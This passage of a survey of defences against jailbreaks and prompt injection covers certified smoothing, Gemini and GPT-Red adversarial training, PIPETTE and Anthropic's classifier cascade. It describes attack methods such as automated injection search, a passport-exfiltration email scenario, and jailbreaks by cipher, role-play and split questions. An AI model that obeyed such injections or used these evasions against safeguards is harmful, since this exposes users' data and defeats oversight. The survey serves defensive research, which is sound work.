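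With GPT-4o as the detector and a defence that replaces tokens at random, the average certified radius on AdvBench was 2.02 changed tokens. This is close to the maximum, since Chen and colleagues estimate that a human judge could have an average radius of 2.12. The maximum is low because changing even one token can make a harmful request harmless, as when "how to make a bomb" becomes "how to make a cake". They note that certificates fall further short of the maximum on longer requests.

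The average certified suffix length was 6.41 tokens, for GPT-4o according to the abstract but for Llama-3-8B according to the results table. The GCG suffixes in the experiments were 20 tokens long. The method also certifies SmoothLLM without assuming that suffixes are fragile, but only against about five added characters. The suffixes that Robey and colleagues generated for Llama 2 averaged 95 characters.

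Chen and colleagues certified only a detector that reads the prompt. They also proposed a way to certify a chatbot's answers, using a judge to decide whether each answer is safe, but acknowledged that they might not get a practical bound that way.

Other researchers have changed what the certificate counts. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a method that combines random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The certificate then depends on both how many tokens changed and how far each one moved, so replacing a word with a near-synonym counts as a smaller change than replacing it with an unrelated word. To handle suffixes, the method pads the prompt with dummy tokens that the attacker may replace, and the certificate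 covers only suffixes with no more tokens than the padding. The finer measure should help most against close substitutes and less against appended gibberish, which doesn't have to resemble the tokens it replaces.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, start from synonym substitutions instead. They group the noisy versions of a prompt by meaning and discard those whose meaning has drifted too far, which should make the vote more consistent and the certificate larger. To save computation, they first extract the core of the request and use a fast method of substituting synonyms. They report larger certified bounds with less computation than earlier methods, in ordinary language tasks and in defending against jailbreaks.

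### Jailbreaks with no original to stay close to

All these certificates start from a harmful request that the detector recognises and cover only limited changes to it. For image classifiers, such a limit is part of the definition of an attack. Only small changes count, because the classifier should change its answer if an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, however the prompt is worded, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt. Two of the paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier used diffusion models to certify ImageNet classifiers, so this criticism does not come from people who dismiss certificates in general.

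A user can reword a request completely without changing its purpose. This may change most of a 16-token prompt, while the best certificates cover about two changes. A role-play prompt can surround the request with hundreds of tokens of story and instructions. In a conversation over many turns, the user may lead the model gradually towards a forbidden answer without sending any message that a filter would reject. Other users split a harmful task into questions that are each harmless, so erasing tokens from one of those questions will never uncover a harmful request.

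The attacks that certificates leave out are also among the most effective. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find more serious failures by hand than automated methods do, while the reverse is true for images. Optimization programs mostly produce gibberish, while the successful manual attacks use personas, long conversations and social pressure, which are hard to express as an objective for a program to maximize.

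A second difficulty is that a certificate against jailbreaks would have to prove that an answer is not harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. An image certificate concerns only a label, and anyone can check whether two labels are the same. To detect successful jailbreaks, researchers first searched answers for fixed phrases and later asked another language model to judge them, which Rando and colleagues describe as circular. Many judge models count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, and attackers can fool them too. People without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

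When Robey and colleagues changed many characters in a prompt, the model often replied that the question consisted of unrelated words and symbols, and some common judges counted this reply as a jailbreak. Even a correct proof about such a judge's verdicts would give little information about harm.

Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every answer right. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including the answers to a series of harmless questions. They see "little hope" of building principled defences while the attacker's goal and options both lack a precise definition.

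### The case for certifying part of the problem

Researchers who work on certificates can reply that suffix attacks are real, and that a certificate against them still holds when new attack programs appear. A filter that looks for gibberish stopped nearly all of GCG's attacks in Robey's tests, but Kumar and colleagues cite later programs that get past such filters by writing natural-looking suffixes. Erase-and-check would reject both kinds of suffix, as long as the suffix was within the length limit and the method's safety filter recognised the original request as harmful.

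The narrow threat model is not a decisive objection either. Researchers studied changes within an ℓp ball around a photograph because a classifier that fails there is certainly not robust, and because everyone could measure progress in the same way. Nobody thought that real attackers would keep to such changes. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding concentrate on similarly restricted, well-defined problems for language models, such as jailbreaks that may only add a prefix of fixed length. Erase-and-check fits that recommendation, even though it does not cover most jailbreaks.

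Researchers can also try to widen the perturbation set from a limited number of token changes to prompts with the same meaning. CluCERT's use of synonyms is a small step in that direction. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a broader approach called SemanticSmooth, which takes the vote over meaning-preserving transformations of a prompt. A learned component chooses the transformations. The paper reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness than other defences across three models and three kinds of jailbreak, but this evidence comes from experiments, not a proof.

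To turn this into a certificate, someone would have to specify which prompts have the same meaning. A list of synonyms is precise but omits most of the ways to reword a request. A language model could recognise many more, but the proof would then depend on that model's judgement, which an attacker can also target. Counting tokens avoids this problem but leaves little room for improvement on short requests, because the best certificates are already close to the human ceiling.

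## Training Gemini and GPT models against automated prompt-injection attackers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use adversarial training to defend their production models against prompt injection. They build automated attackers, collect the injections that work, and train the models to ignore them. A certificate that covers two changed tokens is of little use against prompt injection, because the attacker writes the whole email or web page.

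In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini against automated prompt-injection attackers. They say they did not rely on proofs because formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. They wanted to make attacks harder and more expensive, and they accept that training alone cannot rule them out. Nearly all the figures below for Gemini and GPT models come from the companies that developed them.

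### Stealing a passport number through an email

In one of the team's scenarios, a user mentions a passport number in a conversation with Gemini and later asks for a summary of the latest email. Gemini fetches the email with a function call, a structured command that other software carries out. The attacker sent that email, and it contains an instruction to forward the passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini issues a valid function call that sends the right number to the attacker's address.

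The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so a single text has to work in many different conversations, as it would if emailed to thousands of people. Other scenarios involved calendar entries, social security numbers or password-reset codes. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues created 2,000 artificial conversations with different private data and measured success on 500 that the attacker had not used.

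They used three programs to search for injections:

- **Actor-Critic.** One language model proposes an injection, Gemini's output shows how probable the theft has become, and another model suggests improvements.
- **Beam Search.** The program starts with a plain request and adds random tokens, keeping those that make the theft more probable. The result resembles the gibberish suffixes of GCG, but the search needs no gradients.
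- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).** A language model rewrites the injection in many directions, and the program drops the unpromising branches. It needs only Gemini's answers, not their probabilities.

TAP needs a measure of how close a failed attack came, because the theft itself either happens or doesn't. Shi and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn Gemini's answer into the command the attacker wanted. An answer that calls the right function but leaves out the passport number therefore scores better than an unrelated one.

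In every scenario, at least one of the three attack programs found an injection that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of the test conversations. TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly every scenario. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce. These tests attacked the model directly, without the further safeguards in the public product.

### Turning successful injections into training data

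To train Gemini 2.5, the team built a set of examples in three steps:

1. **Conversations.** They generated a wide range of conversations with different tools, topics and kinds of private data.
2. **Attacks.** They ran the three search programs, then showed the successful injections to a language model and had it write thousands of variations for new situations.
3. **Correct answers.** For each injection that worked, they placed a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, and ran the model again. They kept the answers in which the attack failed, and used a classifier to remove any that still followed the injection.

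They then fine-tuned the model to give these safe answers when it met the injections, as if someone had warned it. Because a Gemini model had written the answers, they were close to how the model already wrote, which reduced the risk of damaging its other abilities. The team also used reinforcement learning, which needs no prepared answers. The model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

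### Gemini's results under static and adaptive attack

Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts used five tools that were not in the fine-tuning data.

The team then reran the search programs against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rate of each program's best injection for stealing a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

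| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points. But a real attacker can choose the most effective program, and TAP still worked in more than half of the email conversations and almost all of the calendar ones. Training stopped nearly all attacks that rely on random tokens but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the static test alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini's robustness.

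Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the team found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. This may have hidden part of the benefit of adversarial training, but it is hard to say how much without a version of Gemini 2.5 that didn't receive that training.

The warning from step 3 also works as a defence on its own. In the calendar scenario, it reduced TAP's success to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% in combination with Gemini 2.5. So a single added instruction did more in this scenario than the fine-tuning did. But users sometimes want the model to share private information, for instance when booking a flight, and a blanket warning would interfere with that.

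Shi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, as evidence that its ordinary ability did not suffer. The score put it level with other top models at its launch. But this compares Gemini with its rivals, not with a version without the adversarial training, so it could miss a small loss. Still, there was no sign of a drop close to the eight points of clean accuracy that Mądry's image classifier lost. Users rarely want an assistant to obey commands in a stranger's email, so a model probably loses little by learning to ignore them.

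### Self-play between GPT-Red and its defenders

Google's team designed its attack programs by hand, whereas OpenAI trained a model to do the attacking. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to automate red-teaming of its browser agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger version that uses self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defender models train against each other.

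GPT-Red may change one tool response in the defender's task, such as a search result or an email, or a small set of files that have no special authority. It may not change the user's request. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is going to alter, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. A round of training goes like this:

1. The system picks a task and a defender.
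2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking a password or deleting a folder.
3. GPT-Red writes drafts, tests them on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Programs and language models check whether the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
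7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's reward has to depend on completing the user's task as well as resisting the attack. A model that stopped working whenever it saw suspicious text would resist every injection, but it would be unusable. A model can refuse a user who asks for bomb-making instructions, but the victim of a prompt injection has asked for something legitimate and still needs it done.

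In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. OpenAI therefore added defenders with different weaknesses, so that GPT-Red had to learn what worked on each. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried its successful attacks on the others, they did not always work.

They also ran smaller experiments to check whether training the attacker helped. Defenders became robust faster and ended up more robust when they trained against a self-play attacker than when they trained against a fixed language model, even one that could test and revise its attacks. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another.

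For the full run, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as it had for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use its capabilities, and deploys only the models that have trained on its attacks. Once GPT-Red was finished, the company used it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, which also included the model's ordinary tasks. The researchers sorted one set of attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the preprint or GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

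The process has the same min-max structure as PGD training, but the attacker's options are very different:

| | PGD training on photographs | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Every colour value, by up to 8 levels | The contents of an email, calendar entry or similar item | One tool response or a few files |
| How it finds an attack | Seven gradient steps | Search programs and prompted language models | A language model that has learned to attack |
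| Models used to develop the attacks | The classifier itself, with its current weights | Earlier Gemini versions | OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 |

The perturbation set for a photograph is a box with a known size, whereas GPT-Red can use any text or image it can produce that passes the validity checks, however little that resembles the original. This suits prompt injection much better than a limit on changed tokens, but it makes the coverage of the training hard to judge. GPT-5.6 is trained only against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red discovers. Mądry and colleagues could check that PGD reached similar losses from many random starting points, but no comparable check exists for everything someone could write in an email.

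### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model. Part of the difference may come from the chance to test attacks first. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack, but did much better when it could try drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

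GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order.

For GPT-5.6, the main results are:

- On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier, which the announcement does not name. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the chatbot as a user and tries to override the instructions of the developer.
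- Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In the contest scenarios, where the injections are indirect, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the figure for these "stronger" injections at about 3.8%. The test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, so the rate in practice should be lower.
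- GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the contest, once the researchers had corrected a grading error.

GPT-5.6 did much worse in other tests. On strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain that OpenAI had held out of training, it resisted attacks at rates from just over 50% to 89%. The researchers had chosen some of these attacks for their strength, and grading errors made a perfect score impossible. But the measured failure rate, which can be 0.05% in one test and over 10% in another, depends as much on the choice of test as on the model.

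Testing a model with the attacker that helped to train it can also overstate its robustness, because the model may have learned to resist only that attacker. This happened with the image classifiers trained against a single-step attack. GPT-Red is far more varied than a single-step attack, and the tests with human-written attacks offer some independent support, but nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-Red to check the results.

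The clearest success was against attacks in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, which succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, even though that model had already had substantial robustness training. Further training reduced the success rate to less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also says that all normal capabilities were unaffected and that the model does not achieve its robustness by refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for this. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the results for prompt injection don't show how well the same approach works in those areas.

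### When a larger haul of attacks gives a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker that finds more successful injections also provides better training data. It used small models with public weights, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

They tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and 97 everyday tasks across office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. Testers can place injections in the data the tools return, then measure how often the agent follows them and how often it completes the user's task with and without an attack.

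He and colleagues ran two published attack models, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 training tasks from a different benchmark. Against Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained Qwen3-4B on each collection and did the same with Llama-8B, once by reinforcement learning and once by having the model copy safe answers.

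They attacked the resulting models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training, including TAP. The table shows how many tasks the most successful method hijacked. The last column gives the results for the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
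| Qwen3-4B, copying safe answers | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying safe answers | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith had the larger collection for both models, but it produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. This evidence is weak because two of those three differences were only one or two tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

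The experiment convincingly shows that thousands of additional successful attacks need not help. He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a single defender settled on a narrow set of strategies.

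### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE-Red gives the attacker an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before. A language model first describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system then reduces these descriptions to a small set of basic strategies, a kind of dictionary. When a new injection works, another language model grades how fully the dictionary explains it, with a score E from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

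success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A reworded version of a familiar trick might have E = 0.9 and earn an extra 0.1, while a new strategy with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. The system rebuilds the dictionary regularly, so a new strategy soon becomes a familiar one and the attacker has to look for another.

Training on these attacks gave the strongest defence in all four comparisons. PIPETTE-Red's collection was also the largest for both models, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The researchers have not compared the language model's grades with human judgments, and they don't claim that a lack of variety fully explains the differences.

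The second half of the method addresses a loss of performance on ordinary tasks, which Google and OpenAI say they avoided. When He and colleagues trained Llama-8B to copy safe answers to RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. With reinforcement learning, it fell to 30%. One likely reason is that the model receives a single reward at the end of a task, which is the same whether it obeyed an injection or gave up too early.

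PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to check whether retrieved text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives a higher reward to tokens that would be more likely if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it. The developer can calculate both probabilities because the injection's location is known during training. With both additions, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B's completion rate rose from 62% to 65%.

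The complete method also resisted attackers fairly well when they could revise an injection about 250 times per task. They hijacked at most 1 of the 40 tasks on Llama-8B, 2 on the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 4 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Without PIPETTE, the same attackers hijacked up to 7, 28 and 37 tasks, respectively. The attackers used a language model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a bigger effort might succeed more often.

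### Success rates over many attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the two rates reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, this gives:

| Attempts | Direct injections (0.05% each) | Stronger injections (3.8% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 3.8% |
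| 10 | 0.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 99% | almost 100% |

An attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 18 attempts if the success rate per attempt is 3.8%, and within nearly 1,400 if it is 0.05%. A certificate, by contrast, holds for any number of attempts within the perturbation set.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Failures may be concentrated in a few situations. If GPT-5.6 always failed in one situation out of 2,000 and never in the others, the average would still be 0.05%, but a thousand attempts in one of the safe situations would all fail. The PIPETTE results suggest that this happens. On GPT-OSS-20B, ready-made injections succeeded 2.2% of the time after training. If attempts were independent, at least one of about 250 would almost always succeed, yet attackers who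 had that many attempts hijacked only 4 of 40 tasks. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks and attacks.

The expected number of victims in a mass attack is easier to estimate, because it equals the success rate times the number of users reached, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the rates held for real users, an injection that reached 10,000 of them would succeed about 5 times at 0.05% and 380 times at 3.8%.

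Attempts that build on earlier ones are more dangerous than the formula implies. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate attempts with one that revised its attack after each response. With the same number of queries, the attacker that revised succeeded more often, and its lead tended to grow with more queries. In Shi and colleagues' tests, injections optimized against the old Gemini worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, but after 2,160 queries to the new model, TAP had produced a single calendar injection that worked in 94.6% of conversations. An attacker could make those queries from their own account before any victim received the injection. After that, the damage would depend mainly on safeguards outside the model, such as limits on the agent's permissions.

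## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and what red-teaming can show

A company can also defend a chatbot without retraining it, by training a separate model to block harmful exchanges. Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers for this. Like the safety filter in erase-and-check, they run outside the chatbot, but they come with no certificate, and the evidence that they work comes from attempts to break them.

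*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. It was built to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person who wants to make such a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. In the paper's simple illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because it works at nearly every step.

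### From a written list to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the permitted half includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The forbidden half includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Anthropic turns the list into a filter as follows:

1. **Examples.** A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, harmless and harmful, and answers them.
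2. **Disguises.** Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. **New attacks.** A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents more, including very long prompts and conversations over several turns.
4. **Training.** The researchers fine-tune language models to tell harmful text from harmless text, adding a large set of ordinary questions to reduce false alarms.

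This is a looser kind of adversarial training than PGD or GPT-Red, because the attacks come mainly from known techniques rather than from a search against the current filter. If a new kind of threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

The first system had two filters. The input classifier checked the whole prompt and also blocked requests to answer in code. The output classifier checked the answer while Claude was writing it, so users could start reading immediately. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

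### The version people attacked and the version that was cheap

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of this system, and their best-known results don't all belong to the same one.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype through a bounty programme, and 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chatbot, which made it impractical as a product.

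The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automatically generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these prompts worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. False alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

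So the thousands of hours of human red-teaming tested a system that was too strict to sell, while the system with the low refusal rate had been tested only with automated prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

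Two features made the demonstration easier to beat than a real product would be. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in normal operation.

### Judging the answer together with its question

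*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers split a forbidden question into harmless pieces, for example by scattering it across the functions of a computer program, and told the model to put it back together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". An output classifier that received only the answer could not link those names to the chemicals.

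Such disguises also make the model less competent. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It can therefore interpret an answer written in a code that the prompt sets up. Testers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as before. But the new classifier used 50% more compute than the previous pair, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

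### How the cascade made the defence affordable

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a cheaper check in front of it. The first check can afford many false alarms, because an alarm only triggers a second check and the user doesn't notice. In the final system, the process is:

1. While Claude writes, a probe calculates a score for the exchange.
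2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. About 94.5% of traffic needs no further check.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, evaluates the whole exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The probe is a linear classifier like the two-number example at the start, but with far more inputs. Claude calculates many internal values, called activations, for every token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion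 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was harder than running it. The training examples carry one label for a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening. The researchers instead weighted the loss at each token t by

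exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where z_t is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. A token with a score of −5 gets less than 1% of the weight of a token with a score of 0, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy one. The averaging prevents a single odd token from blocking an answer.

The probe and the external classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they catch more attacks together than either does alone. The researchers measured this on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. This was a static test, because nobody had written those attacks to fool the combination.

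The saving follows from simple arithmetic. If running the second classifier on all traffic costs 1, a cascade costs the price of the first check plus the share of traffic it passes on. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a small language model as the first check, at about a third of the price, and it passed on about 10%:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%:

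0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

The second figure is about one-eighth of the first, which matches the reported saving. The small model had used about 77% of the earlier cascade's compute, so replacing it with a probe that uses very little removed most of the total.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a 40-fold reduction in computation as its headline figure, but this is relative to the single exchange classifier, the version that used the most. The final system uses about 29 times less computation than the previous generation. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because newer models and more efficient software had already cut the second classifier's computation by about two-thirds. The paper puts the added computation at roughly 1%, whereas erase-and-check has to run its filter many times for every prompt.

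To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the final system in shadow deployment for a month from December 2025, meaning that it processed real traffic but its decisions didn't affect users. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation on production traffic. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop, but that compares it with the original system's 0.38%, which came from a different measurement. The two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one.

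### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

For each version, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a strategy that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming the final system, testers found one such attack and no universal jailbreak.

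| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
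| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The ranking rests on very small counts. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. Even if every query were an independent trial, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is somewhat better, because the three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate.

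A bigger problem is that the rate is not the probability that an attack will succeed. As with prompt injection, attackers learn from earlier attempts, so queries are not independent trials. The person who broke the final system needed about 30 hours. Once someone has such an attack, they may be able to reuse it with a high chance of success, which the rate of one in 198,000 does not measure. The rate also depends on how people search. If a tester automates the work and sends ten times as many queries to find the same jailbreak, the rate becomes ten times lower even though the product is no safer.

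Testers' effort and the test conditions also differed between versions. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate instead of a count to allow for the unequal number of queries, but a rate can't correct for differences in testers' skill or the contest rules. Starting with the tests of the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered only a few questions. Some of these changes make attacks easier to find, while others give testers less reason to pursue or report a partial success. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

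Testers who are paid by result also look for the easiest way to get paid. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports in the 2025 bounty programme mostly exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless. Others got the model to write very long answers, which earned points because they happened to mention enough items on the grader's list. These reports made the classifiers look weaker than they were.

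Other failures come from the system around the classifier. One report in the same programme looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged a response. A classifier also can't protect traffic that bypasses it. The Next Web's headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that red-teaming the filters would not reveal.

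In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got the two-stage cascade to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result held for the participants but not for more capable attackers.

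The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Tests of deployed classifiers in 2026

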